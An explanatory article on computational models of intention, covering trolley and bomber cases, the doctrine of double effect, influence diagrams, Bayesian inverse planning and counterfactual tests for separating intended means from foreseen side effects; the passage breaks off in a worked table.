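# Computational models that separate intended means from foreseen side effects in observed choices

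## Means, side effects and what a single choice can show

Most actions have several effects, and the agent usually acts for the sake of only some of them. Someone who mows the lawn on a Sunday morning gets short grass and also wakes the neighbours. Computational models of intention are formal procedures for separating the outcomes an agent sought from those it merely expected, given some account of the agent's situation. Cognitive scientists build these models to explain how people judge one another, and computer scientists have adapted them to describe the behaviour of artificial agents. The distinction is much older than either field and comes from moral philosophy and the law.

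### Two trolley cases

In the side track case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. An agent at a switch can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop track variant, the side track rejoins the main line at a point before the five people, so a diverted trolley would still hit them if the body of the one person on the loop did not stop it.

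If the agent throws the switch in both cases, five people live and one dies, and the hand moves the same way. On the side track, the five live because the trolley has gone elsewhere, so they would still live if the one person jumped clear. On the loop, they live because the trolley hits the one person, so they would die if that person jumped clear.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Thomson (1985) described both cases, building on a puzzle of Philippa Foot's in which the agent is the trolley's driver. She also proposed a way to distinguish them. An agent uses the one to save the five only if the rescue would have been impossible had the one vanished just before the agent acted. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients needs the visitor, and the agent in the loop case needs the man on the loop in the same way. The agent in the side-track case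 doesn't need anyone on the side track. Thomson still thought that the agent may turn the trolley in both cases, and that an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference. The models require only that the cases differ in structure, which one can accept while denying that the difference matters morally.

### Ends, means and foreseen side effects

An *end* is an outcome the agent values for its own sake. A *means* is an outcome the agent brings about because it leads to an end, whether or not the agent likes it. A *foreseen side effect* is an outcome the agent expects from its action but does not act to produce. An *intended outcome* is either an end or a means. For a well-meaning agent at the switch, the end in both cases is the survival of the five. Hitting the one person is a means on the loop track and a foreseen side effect on the side track.

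Intending an outcome is different from wanting it, though people often confuse the two. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends to remove the leg but regrets having to, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The regret does not make the loss of the leg a side effect. In *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff allows that an agent may even want a foreseen side effect. It is still a side effect if bringing it about is no part of her reason for acting.

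### Bratman's two bombers

Trolley cases contain very little psychology, so philosophers usually turn to a pair of wartime pilots for a fuller picture of what intending something involves. Michael Bratman describes them in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in a passage that Information Philosopher's web page *Double Effect* reprints. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorize the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a lot and has decided that the military gain outweighs it. Both pilots expect the deaths, and both raids do the enemy the same damage, but only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

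On Bratman's account, "intends" is more than a label because an intention plays a particular part in the rest of an agent's planning. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2022) lists three features of intentions that Bratman identified. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out, rules out incompatible options for as long as the agent holds on to it, and usually leads the agent to try to carry it out.

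Terror Bomber's attitude to the deaths has all three features. He has to work out when the school is full and which bombs will get through its roof. If another raid he is considering would frighten the teachers into evacuating, he has to drop that raid or give up his plan. He also tries to kill the children, adjusting his aim if he misses. Strategic Bomber faces no such problem. He would be relieved to hear of an evacuation, and he could leave the rest of his plan as it was.

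*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), a paper on learning agents, draws on Duff's account to give a similar, compact test. An agent intends those effects whose absence would have made the action a failure, as the agent saw it when acting. Under this test, Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths because his raid fails if they survive, whatever else he hits, while Strategic Bomber's raid still succeeds if the plant burns and the children survive.

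All of these marks concern what the agent would do next, or would do if things went differently. A single raid may show none of them, so an observer who saw bombs fall on a plant and the school next to it could not tell which pilot had dropped them.

Bratman took seriously an objection to distinguishing intended means from foreseen side effects at all. A clear-headed Strategic Bomber compares the whole package, raid and deaths together, with staying at home, and he chooses the package. If deciding on something is a way of coming to intend it, then he intends the deaths. Bratman replied that an agent chooses whole packages but need not intend every part of them. Peet prefers to keep the link between deciding and intending, and argues that an intention always involves a comparison. In Peet's example, a man accepts $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas, discovers a family inside and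 keeps pumping. He intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but not *rather than let them live*, since he would gladly fill the house in a way that spared them. The objection has some force against any model in which an agent adds up the good and bad of each option and picks the best total, because each total also covers a whole package, and a death adds −1 to it whether the death is a means or a side effect.

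Di Nucci points out in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the bomber story leaves open both the facts of the two pilots' worlds and much of their psychology, so a reader who judges the pilots differently may be responding to something other than means and side effects. The trolley pair is easier to control because one can hold the numbers constant and change only the track.

### The doctrine of double effect

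Much of the interest in the distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, the rule that harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect where it would be wrong as an end or a means. Philosophers usually credit it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he does not intend the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formulation by Joseph Mangan from 1949, under which a person may do something with one good and one bad effect if four conditions hold together:

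1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Throwing a switch is morally neutral in itself, and saving five people when one dies is presumably proportionate. The verdict therefore depends on what the agent intends and on how the good effect comes about. The side-track case passes on both counts, but the loop-track case fails, at least if the bad effect includes the collision as well as the resulting death.

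The doctrine does not permit every unintended harm. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine to relieve the pain of kidney stones may foresee the death without intending it, but the act is still plainly wrong because the harm far outweighs the relief. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives.

Applying the rule requires knowing which effects the agent intended, and in the trolley cases readers learn this from the story. People tend to judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues sought a model that would account for this judgment without a human reader supplying the intention.

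### Drawing the side track

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, had already worked out a logic in which an agent can be committed to a goal without intending every side effect it foresees. But Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that such frameworks usually take intention as primitive, meaning that the modeller specifies it directly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted to derive intention from the agent's decision problem, which they represented as an *influence diagram*. This is a causal graph with nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities (numbers that measure how good or bad a result is for the agent), in which arrows run from causes to what they affect.

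Here is the side track, with decisions in square brackets, states in round ones and utilities in angle brackets:

```
[throw?] --> (which track?) --> (five hit?) --> (five die?) --> <+5 if they live>
    |               |
    |               +---------> (one hit?)  --> (one dies?) --> <-1 if he dies>
    |
    +--> <-0.1 if thrown>
```

The diagram for the loop track needs one more arrow, from "one hit?" to "five hit?", because the collision with the one person keeps the trolley from hitting the five.

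The 5 and the −1 come from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who count each life as one. They also apply a small penalty for departing from the default of leaving the switch alone, but don't give a figure. The 0.1 is an illustrative value for this penalty, small enough that it never outweighs a life and large enough that nobody throws a switch when doing so brings no benefit. Leaving the switch alone has a value of zero.

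A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does at each decision, given what it then knows. With a single switch and nothing to find out first, there are only two policies, throw and leave. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome)

When the effects are certain, the sum has only one term. Throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 and leaving it is worth 0, so an agent who maximizes expected utility throws it. If the switch jammed one time in ten and the trolley then hit the five, throwing it would be worth 0.9 × 3.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 3.5, and the agent would still throw it.

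A diagram used to judge intention has to show the situation as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a stock example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

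### From the diagram to intention

These models share the *counterfactual test*, which counts an outcome as intended if the agent would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome not depended on its action. Halpern (2018) states it in nearly these terms in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Ward and colleagues suppose that the outcome is guaranteed, then check whether some other action becomes just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. The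 formal definitions built on this idea differ, but they agree on simple cases like these.

The test resembles Thomson's. She considered whether the agent *could* still have saved the five without the one, while the modellers consider whether the agent *would* still have chosen the same action. The modellers therefore need to know the agent's utilities as well as the layout of the track.

An observer who sees an agent throw a switch therefore has to find out what the agent values and which outcomes its choice depended on.

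An observer can learn little about an agent's values from one throw of the switch. If the survival of the five is worth *v* to the agent and the death of the one is worth *w*, throwing beats leaving whenever *v* + *w* is greater than 0.1. If the agent maximizes utility, the observer can infer only that this inequality holds. The rescuer, with *v* = 5 and *w* = −1, satisfies it. So does a murderer who cares nothing for the five (*v* = 0) and values the death of the man on the side track at *w* = 1; the throw is worth 0.9 to him. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to see them at other switches, with other people on the tracks.

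Suppose the observer has done that and knows that this agent is the rescuer, with exactly the numbers in the diagram. The numbers, the action and the total of 3.9 are all the same on the loop. Even a causal model can miss the difference if it is too sparse. Halpern writes the side track as two equations: the five die if the agent does not pull the lever, and the one dies if he does. Both equations are also true of the loop. The cases differ because only the loop has an arrow from hitting the one to sparing the five, and no list of the agent's values contains that arrow.

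With the arrow in place, the test gives different results for the side track and the loop. Suppose the one person would be hit whether or not the rescuer threw the switch. On the side track, throwing it would still save the five, for a gain of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so the rescuer would throw it, and hitting the one is a side effect. On the loop, the collision would stop the trolley and save the five either way. Throwing the switch would only subtract 0.1, so the rescuer would leave it alone. Hitting the one is therefore intended on the loop, even though the rescuer assigns the same −1 to that person's death as before.

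In a version with the same side track but different values, a bystander with *v* = 5 slightly dislikes the man on the side track, and his death is worth +0.05 to the bystander. If the five were already safe, that would not make up for the trouble of throwing the switch (0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05), so the bystander would not throw it. With the five in danger, the bystander throws the switch, and would do the same if the man were going to die anyway. The death is welcome but still a side effect, because the bystander did not throw the switch to bring it about.

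## Inferring what an agent values from its choices across alternatives

Hitting the man on the loop counted as the rescuer's means only because the observer already knew the rescuer's values. Observers usually don't know an agent's values, and a single throw of the switch is consistent with both the rescuer's values and the murderer's. But an observer can still consider what values would lead someone to reject the options the agent turned down.

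### Utility as a sum of weights

To make that question precise, modellers split the agent's utility into parts. Each outcome that might matter to the agent gets a weight, and the utility of an option is the sum of the weights of the outcomes it leads to:

U(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the amount of outcome i that the option produces (often just 1 or 0), and wᵢ is how much the agent cares about it. A negative weight on a harm means the agent would give something up to avoid it. A zero weight means the agent doesn't care about it, and a positive weight means the agent would give something up to have it happen.

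Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, use this form to model choices between bundles of welcome items, such as sweets, or unwelcome ones, such as electric shocks. The form assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on what comes with it. This is false for items that are needed together, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, but it is a reasonable starting assumption for lives on separate tracks.

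The outcomes can also be other people's fortunes. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, write an agent's utility as a mixture of its own welfare and everyone else's:

U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × Σ aⱼ × (welfare of person j)

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about others overall, and aⱼ is the weight the agent gives to person j's welfare. These weights come from a short list of relationships, such as kinship, membership of the same group and a history of returned favours, so an observer who has seen a woman put her brother first can guess how she will treat a cousin the observer has never met. Because each aⱼ also lies between 0 and 1, an agent in this model can ignore someone's welfare but can never want it to fall, and an observer using the model would never detect malice. A model for sorting harms has to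 allow negative weights on other people's welfare.

An outcome's weight alone is not enough to determine whether the agent intended it, as the examples of the amputating surgeon and the bystander at the switch showed. But the counterfactual test uses the weights as input, so an error in them carries through to its conclusion about intention.

### Running a planner backwards

Suppose for a moment that the observer did know the weights and wanted to predict the choice. Real agents slip, and no list of weights includes everything that moves them, so the prediction should be a probability. Most of these models use the *softmax* rule:

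P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(b)), summing over every available option b

The agent is more likely to pick better options, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. The inverse, 1/β, is called the *temperature*. With two options and a temperature of 1, the agent picks an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time.

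*Inverse planning* uses the same rule in the other direction. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible set of weights before seeing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choice, options) ∝ P(choice | weights, options) × P(weights)

Observing a choice raises the probability of weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of those that made it unlikely. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Every term that involves the choice also includes the available options, because how likely an act is depends on what else the agent could have done.

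Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason about goals in this way. They showed 16 participants 99 short animations of what they said were intelligent aliens. In each animation, a dot moved across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked goals, with a wall in the way. The animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step (or √2 for a diagonal step) until it reaches its goal, so it tends to take short routes.

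The method is clearest in two of their stimuli, where the dot took the same path around a wall but only one of the walls had a gap. When the wall was solid, going around it was the shortest way to both goal A and goal B, and participants split their bets between the two. When the wall had a gap, participants thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

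Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model against the ratings. In this experiment, a version in which the agent occasionally changes its goal on the way did better than a version with a single fixed goal, a version with stops along the way, and a crude rule that names whichever object the dot last moved towards. The crude rule agrees with the others on most simple paths, so they had to include awkward paths to tell them apart.

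An alien in a maze has one goal, causes no significant side effects, and can see the whole maze. Psychologists have since used influence diagrams, also called decision networks, to model cases where the observer is unsure what the agent knows as well as what it wants. *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* (Jern and Kemp, 2011) reports two experiments in which participants inferred what another person knew or valued. The diagrams predicted their answers better than several alternative models did. *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices* (Jern and Kemp, 2015) reports four more experiments, which first had people predict others' choices and then had them infer goals and knowledge from choices. Decision networks again fitted the data better than the competing models.

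### One act against different alternatives

In an example with invented figures, a lorry driver earns 5 for delivering a load, and his route across a farmer's field ruins the crop. The observer wants to know the driver's weight on the ruined crop and considers only three values, −2 if he dislikes it, 0 if he does not care and +2 if he wants it. Since most drivers do not want to harm farmers, the priors are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The temperature is 1.

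On the first day the field road is the only road, and the driver can either take it or stay at home, which has a utility of 0. Crossing the field is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to a driver who dislikes the damage, 5 to one who doesn't care and 7 to one who wants it. All three types would almost certainly go, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, so seeing the driver go barely changes the observer's probabilities for the three types, which become 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05.

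Now start again from the priors and add a second road, which runs around the field, harms nothing and costs 1 more in fuel. Going around is worth 4 to every driver. The reluctant driver should take it, since crossing is worth only 3 to him, and at this temperature he crosses 27% of the time. The indifferent driver crosses 73% of the time to save the fuel, and the malicious one 95%. If the driver crosses, the observer multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the three products to add up to 1:

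- dislikes the damage: 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.202, which becomes 0.51
- does not care: 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.146, which becomes 0.37
- wants the damage: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048, which becomes 0.12

The next day the field is muddy, and crossing it is now 1 unit harder than going around. The driver crosses anyway. A reluctant driver would do that 5% of the time, an indifferent one 27% and a malicious one 73%. Starting from the previous day's results, the observer now assigns a probability of 0.11 to the driver being reluctant, 0.47 to indifferent and 0.42 to malicious.

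| What the driver turned down by crossing | Dislikes the damage | Does not care | Wants the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (priors) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Staying at home | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| A harmless road costing 1 more | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| The same, then a harmless road costing 1 less | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The driver did the same thing to the same field every time, so nearly all the evidence came from the alternatives the driver rejected. After the muddy day, malice is still slightly less probable than indifference because so few drivers were malicious to begin with. If the driver crossed the mud again, the probability of malice would rise to about 0.70.

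The roads also affect whether a driver who wants the crop ruined crosses for that reason. On the dry day, he would cross to save fuel even if the crop were already lost, so ruining it is a welcome side effect. On the muddy day, he would go around if the crop were already lost, so he crosses in order to ruin it.

### Which choices people find informative

Jern and colleagues explain the same pattern through the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the choice averaged over every set of weights the agent might have. If someone takes four different sweets, including sweet X, over a single sweet of another kind, we learn very little about how much they like X, because almost anyone would choose four sweets over one. We learn a lot more when someone gives up four sweets to get just X, since few people would do that unless they strongly liked it.

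An observer can go wrong here by considering only one of the two probabilities. A driver who wanted to ruin the crop would have acted as this one did on the first day with a probability of 0.999, but any other driver would also have been expected to act that way. Jern and colleagues connect reasoning from the first fact alone to what social psychologists call pseudo-diagnostic inference, in which people consider how well a character trait would explain an act but forget to consider how well its absence would.

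In their first experiment, participants saw 47 choices that other people had made and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. The model's predictions agreed with the rankings. A second experiment extended a 1974 study in which people compared pairs of choices, and the model accounted for a result that earlier theories could not explain. Those theories relied on features of the choice, such as whether the chosen option was the only one containing the item, and had no settled rule for cases where the features supported different conclusions. An inverse model doesn't need a separate rule for these cases, because the features matter only through their effect on how likely the choice was. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating computational models of preference learning*, had already compared the two approaches on a task designed for the purpose, and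 the results also favoured the inverse model.

These results concern which choices people treat as strong evidence that someone likes something. The choices mostly involve sweets rather than deaths. The results show that people draw inferences in roughly this way, but not that the inferences are correct about any particular person.

### Inferring desires, norms and intentions together

At the switch, an observer is usually unsure about several things at once. If the agent turns a trolley away from one man and into two others, it matters whether the one man is her brother, and how much she thinks a brother should count. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore infer the agent's desires, the norm she follows and her intentions in one calculation. In their model the value to her of sparing the people on a track is

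D = n × k × e

where n is the number of people, k is +1 if she wants them to live and −1 if she wants them dead, and e is a random factor that stands for errors and anything left out.

The prior specifies how common each kind of agent is. With the reported values, the agent has a 10% chance of wanting as many deaths as possible, which makes k negative on both tracks. Otherwise, k on each track separately has a 5% chance of being negative. The agent also has a 55% chance of following a norm of valuing loved ones more, and then her brother counts the same as 30 strangers. If she doesn't follow the norm, he counts the same as anyone else.

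The overall probability of an action under this prior has no neat formula, so they estimate the posterior by *rejection sampling*:

1. Draw a set of desires and a norm from the prior, which fills in the utilities in the influence diagram.
2. Find the best policy for an agent with those utilities, and work out which outcomes that agent intends.
3. Keep the draw if the policy matches what the real agent did, and throw it away if it doesn't.
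4. Repeat many times. The share of the kept draws with some feature, such as an intention to harm, estimates its probability.

With one switch and two tracks, one can also do the calculation by hand. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from the reported prior, assuming that e is exponentially distributed and ignoring the small penalty for throwing the switch. Before the agent acts, the probability that she wants the people on the side track dead is 0.145. She throws the switch in every row.

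| Main track | Side track | Chance she wants those on the side track dead | Chance she follows the loved-ones norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Her brother | Two strangers | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Two strangers | Her brother | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In the ordinary side track case, throwing the switch is evidence *against* wanting the death, because the most common malicious agent in this prior wants as many deaths as possible and would usually have let the trolley hit the five. Turning the trolley away from one stranger and into two makes an agent look much more malicious, but most of the probability still goes to agents who wish nobody dead and misjudged.

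With the brother on the main track, the norm is another possible explanation for the same throw, and suspicion falls from 0.29 to 0.12. With the brother on the side track, the agent may think that all lives count equally, or she may want her brother dead, and the throw raises the probability of both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had noticed that people's judgments shift between these two explanations, so they did not infer desires first and norms afterwards.

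### The presumption of good intention

In the driver's first delivery and the ordinary side track case, the final probabilities depended heavily on the prior. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie investigate which prior people actually use. They observe that the same causal structure allows at least two intention structures. A rescuer intends the rescue and causes the death as a side effect, while a murderer intends the death and causes the rescue as a side effect. They propose that people presume the rescuer's intentions unless they have evidence to the contrary.

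In the first experiment, adults read one of three versions of a side track story. The first version did not explain why the agent threw the switch, the second stated that he meant to save the five, and the third stated that he meant to kill the one. Readers then chose whether he had acted "to save" the five or "to kill" the one. Of the 60 readers who were not told his intention, 59 chose "to save", nearly the same proportion as among those told he meant to save the five (53 of 54).

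Levine and colleagues saw that inverse planning offered another explanation. An agent who wanted people to die would have done nothing and let the trolley hit five people, so throwing the switch is evidence that the agent wanted to save lives. Their second experiment removed that evidence by putting one person on the main track and five on the side track. Throwing the switch then caused four more deaths than doing nothing, but 54 of the 57 readers given no other information still said that the agent had acted to save the one person.

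The third experiment tested the same question with children aged three to six. In their story, a girl puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies and sends it to eat one other child's cookie. The experimenters asked whether the girl had made that child sad on purpose and whether she should have done it.

| Share of participants | Told nothing | Told the intention was good | Told the intention was bad |
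|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, five saved and one killed: acted to save | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| the act was permissible | 72% | 78% | 49% |
| Adults, one saved and five killed: acted to save | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| the act was permissible | 30% | 35% | 18% |
| Children: not on purpose | 66% | 60% | 14% |
| she should have done it | 60% | 72% | 22% |

The adult results are hard to explain without a presumption in the agent's favour, and it seems to be a strong one. With the prior from the 2015 model, an agent who turns the trolley from one stranger into five has about a 0.49 chance of wanting the five dead. But that probability is not directly comparable with the adult percentages, which measure how many readers chose an answer, not how confident each reader was. Readers had to pick one of two answers, so someone who was 60% sure of a good motive and someone who was 99% sure would both have ticked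 "to save". They also could not answer that the agent had wanted both.

The evidence from children is weaker. Those who were told nothing answered much like those who were told that the girl meant well, but more than a third of each group said she had made the child sad on purpose. They may have doubted her motives or taken "on purpose" to mean something closer to "knowingly".

Levine and colleagues leave open whether people learn the presumption from experience or are born with something like it. They also expect information about the agent's history or relationships to override it. A presumption that is accurate for strangers at a switch could be badly wrong about a pilot in wartime. In a case like the driver's first day, where the available options reveal almost nothing, watching the agent's behaviour won't correct the error.

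### Outcomes that always come together

An observer cannot always work out an agent's weights from its choices, however many choices the observer sees. If two outcomes always occur together, the agent's utility depends only on the sum of their weights. A pilot who bombs munitions plants that all stand next to schools might put +7 on destroying the plant and −2 on the children's deaths, or +3 on the plant and +2 on the deaths. Both pairs sum to 5, so they give every raid the same probability. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, even after a hundred raids.

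Jern and colleagues give an example with lower stakes. Alice orders the only boxed lunch that has an eggplant sandwich, which is also the only one with a cookie. She may love eggplant, or she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the sandwich. Adding a box with a cookie but no eggplant to the menu would help distinguish these explanations. In the bombing case, the option of attacking a munitions plant in open country would help in the same way, because it would separate destroying the plant from killing civilians.

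Choices also provide no evidence about how much an agent values an outcome that follows from every option. The outcome adds the same amount to each option's utility, and this amount cancels out because the softmax rule depends only on differences in utility. If the crop will fail whichever road the driver takes, an observer can't infer from his choice of road how much he values the crop.

More data helps only when the choices vary. In simulations, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum had a learner watch up to 2,000 decisions in a society of 20 agents, with different amounts of welfare at stake each time. The learner soon worked out the values of its own kin and group, but remained quite unsure about the other group, whom it rarely saw.

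### Options the agent did not have

If the road around the field was closed to lorries, or the driver had never heard of it, his only alternative on both days was to stay at home. An observer who sees the road on a map and assumes that he turned it down twice will get the figures in the table above, with a 0.42 probability that he wants to ruin the crop. Correcting the alternatives and changing nothing else gives probabilities of about 0.69 that he dislikes the damage, 0.25 that he doesn't care and 0.07 that he wants to ruin the crop.

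This error is usually called *choice set misspecification*. The observer is right about the act and the rule of choice but wrong about the available options, and so mistakes someone who caused damage reluctantly for a vandal. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the driver knew about a harmless road and the observer doesn't, the observer will mistake a malicious choice for an ordinary delivery.

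The alternatives that matter are the ones the agent believed it had. Baker and colleagues avoided having to infer beliefs by assuming that their aliens could see the whole maze and so knew what was there. They also sketched a more general scheme in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to see. This is more realistic, but the observer must then infer beliefs as well as goals, because a detour can come from an unusual goal or from ignorance of the shortcut.

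### Mistakes that look like preferences

Baker and colleagues introduce their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. A model with one fixed goal per agent can account for her path only by lowering β, which means treating the turn as noise. A model with richer goals can explain the turn as purposeful. Using the first model may therefore mean missing a real purpose, while using the second may mean attributing a purpose to an accidental movement.

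The same trade-off affects inferences about harms. The observer of the lorry driver assumed a temperature of 1. If the observer instead thinks the driver is much more careful (β = 3), the chance of malice after the same two crossings is 0.84, because a careful driver is unlikely to cross a muddy field by accident. If the observer thinks he is very erratic (β = 0.2), the chance is only 0.09.

The choices don't fully determine β either. Only the product of β and the weights enters the softmax rule, so an agent with β = 1 and weights of 5 and −2 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 and weights of 2.5 and −1. Behaviour can reveal how much the agent cares about one outcome relative to another and relative to its own noise, but it can't distinguish weak preferences followed reliably from strong ones followed unreliably. This rescaling preserves the sign of each weight, which is what matters for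 telling malice from reluctance. But an agent that regularly makes the same mistake, such as misjudging which road is shorter, will still appear to value whatever the mistake produces.

People seem to allow for some of this. In the third experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants did not expect other people to choose the best option every time.

### Learning beliefs and desires from recorded movements

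In classical inverse planning, the modeller must specify the options, the costs and the rule of choice in advance. Recent work tries to learn part of this from data. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network on the paths of simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and beliefs, some of them false, about which places were open. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then combines both estimates with the current path so far to predict the destination.

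Halfway through a walk, the network's first guess at the destination was right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian inverse planner that had a nearly exact model of how the pedestrians moved. By the end of the walk, the planner was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. The network's advantage is that researchers can edit its estimates and see how its predictions change. When the researchers replaced an estimated wish to attend class with a wish for food, the predicted destinations shifted towards places to eat. When they marked a destination as closed, the network gave it a lower probability. The network's estimates of false beliefs were much less reliable, scoring 33% on a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its findings that were correct.

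Outcomes that always occur together remain a problem for the network. Doering and colleagues trained it with the true beliefs and preferences from the simulator, and they explicitly do not claim that one could recover these from behaviour alone. Recordings of real people do not include labels for beliefs and preferences.

The method also does not separate means from side effects. It equates an agent's intention with its destination, and each walk has exactly one. If a pedestrian tramples a flower bed on the way to lunch, the trampling is part of the route and has no separate weight for the network to estimate. For the method to treat the trampling as a possible side effect, the simulator would need to record the damage, include pedestrians who mind it to different degrees, and sometimes offer them another route.

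## Testing which outcomes the choice depended on

An observer who knows what an agent values still has to find out which outcomes led it to act on a particular occasion, as the lorry driver's dry and muddy days showed. The counterfactual test does this by supposing that the action had no effect on a given outcome and checking whether the agent would still have acted.

The two main ways to formalize whether a choice depended on an outcome are to delete the outcome from the agent's decision problem and to guarantee the outcome whatever the agent does.

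### Deleting an outcome

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues delete it. Their procedure starts from the influence diagram:

1. Find the best policy for the full diagram, and note the value each node takes when the agent follows it.
2. Delete a set of nodes and find the best policy for the diagram that remains.
3. If the best policy has changed, check whether deleting only some of those nodes would have changed it too. If not, the set is an intention of the agent, along with the values noted in step 1.

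In the side-track case, suppose we delete every node about the one person (the hit, the death and the −1). Throwing the switch is then worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 and leaving it is worth 0. The rescuer still throws it, so those nodes are side effects. If we instead delete every node about the five, throwing the switch is worth −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 and the rescuer leaves it alone, so the choice depended on the five.

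In the loop case, deleting only the death leaves a man who is hit but survives. Throwing the switch is then worth 4.9, so the best policy stays the same and the death is not part of the intention. If the collision is deleted instead, nothing stops the trolley on the loop, so the five die either way and throwing the switch only incurs a 0.1 penalty. The rescuer would leave the switch alone, which makes hitting the man intended. This split between an intended collision and an unintended death depends on giving them separate nodes. Without the penalty, both policies would be worth 0 after the collision is deleted, and there would be no single best policy to compare with the original one.

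The procedure is a little loose when one outcome spans several nodes. In the side-track case, the survival of the five is represented by whether the trolley hits them, whether they die, and the utility of their living. Deleting any one of these nodes would make the rescuer leave the switch alone, so strictly speaking each is a separate intention. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the whole chain as intended, which amounts to pooling the smallest sets of nodes whose deletion would change the choice.

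The other unresolved problem is that a deleted node may have had arrows leading out of it. Once "one hit?" is deleted from the loop diagram, something else has to determine whether the trolley hits the five. The calculation above assumed the same outcome as if there had been no collision. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues evidently reason about the loop this way too, but they don't give a general rule.

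### Guaranteeing an outcome

In 2018 Halpern, working with Kleiman-Weiner, published a version in which every outcome stays in the model. Equations take the place of the diagram, and the agent may be unsure which equations are the right ones, in which case its expected utility averages over the candidates. The test then runs like this:

1. Work out the expected utility of the action *a* that the agent chose.
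2. Pick a set of outcomes and hold each one at the value that *a* would give it.
3. With those outcomes held, work out the expected utility of the alternatives in a *reference set*, which contains the actions with which the modeller compares *a*.
4. If some alternative is now at least as good as *a*, and holding only some of the outcomes would not have been enough, the agent intends to affect every outcome in the set.

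If O stands for the outcomes held and REF(a) for the reference set, the condition in step 4 is

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O held as under a), taken over every a′ in REF(a)

and the inequality must fail for every smaller set contained in O.

The test identifies a variable, such as whether the five live, so the wording is "intends to affect." Identifying which value of the variable the agent intended requires a further definition, which matters only when the agent is unsure what its action will do.

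The rescuer's only alternative to throwing the switch is leaving it alone. Throwing it is worth 3.9 on both tracks, so an outcome (or set of outcomes) passes the test if guaranteeing it would make leaving the switch alone worth at least 3.9.

| Track | What happens without a throw | Value of leaving the switch | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | The trolley turns onto the side track | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |
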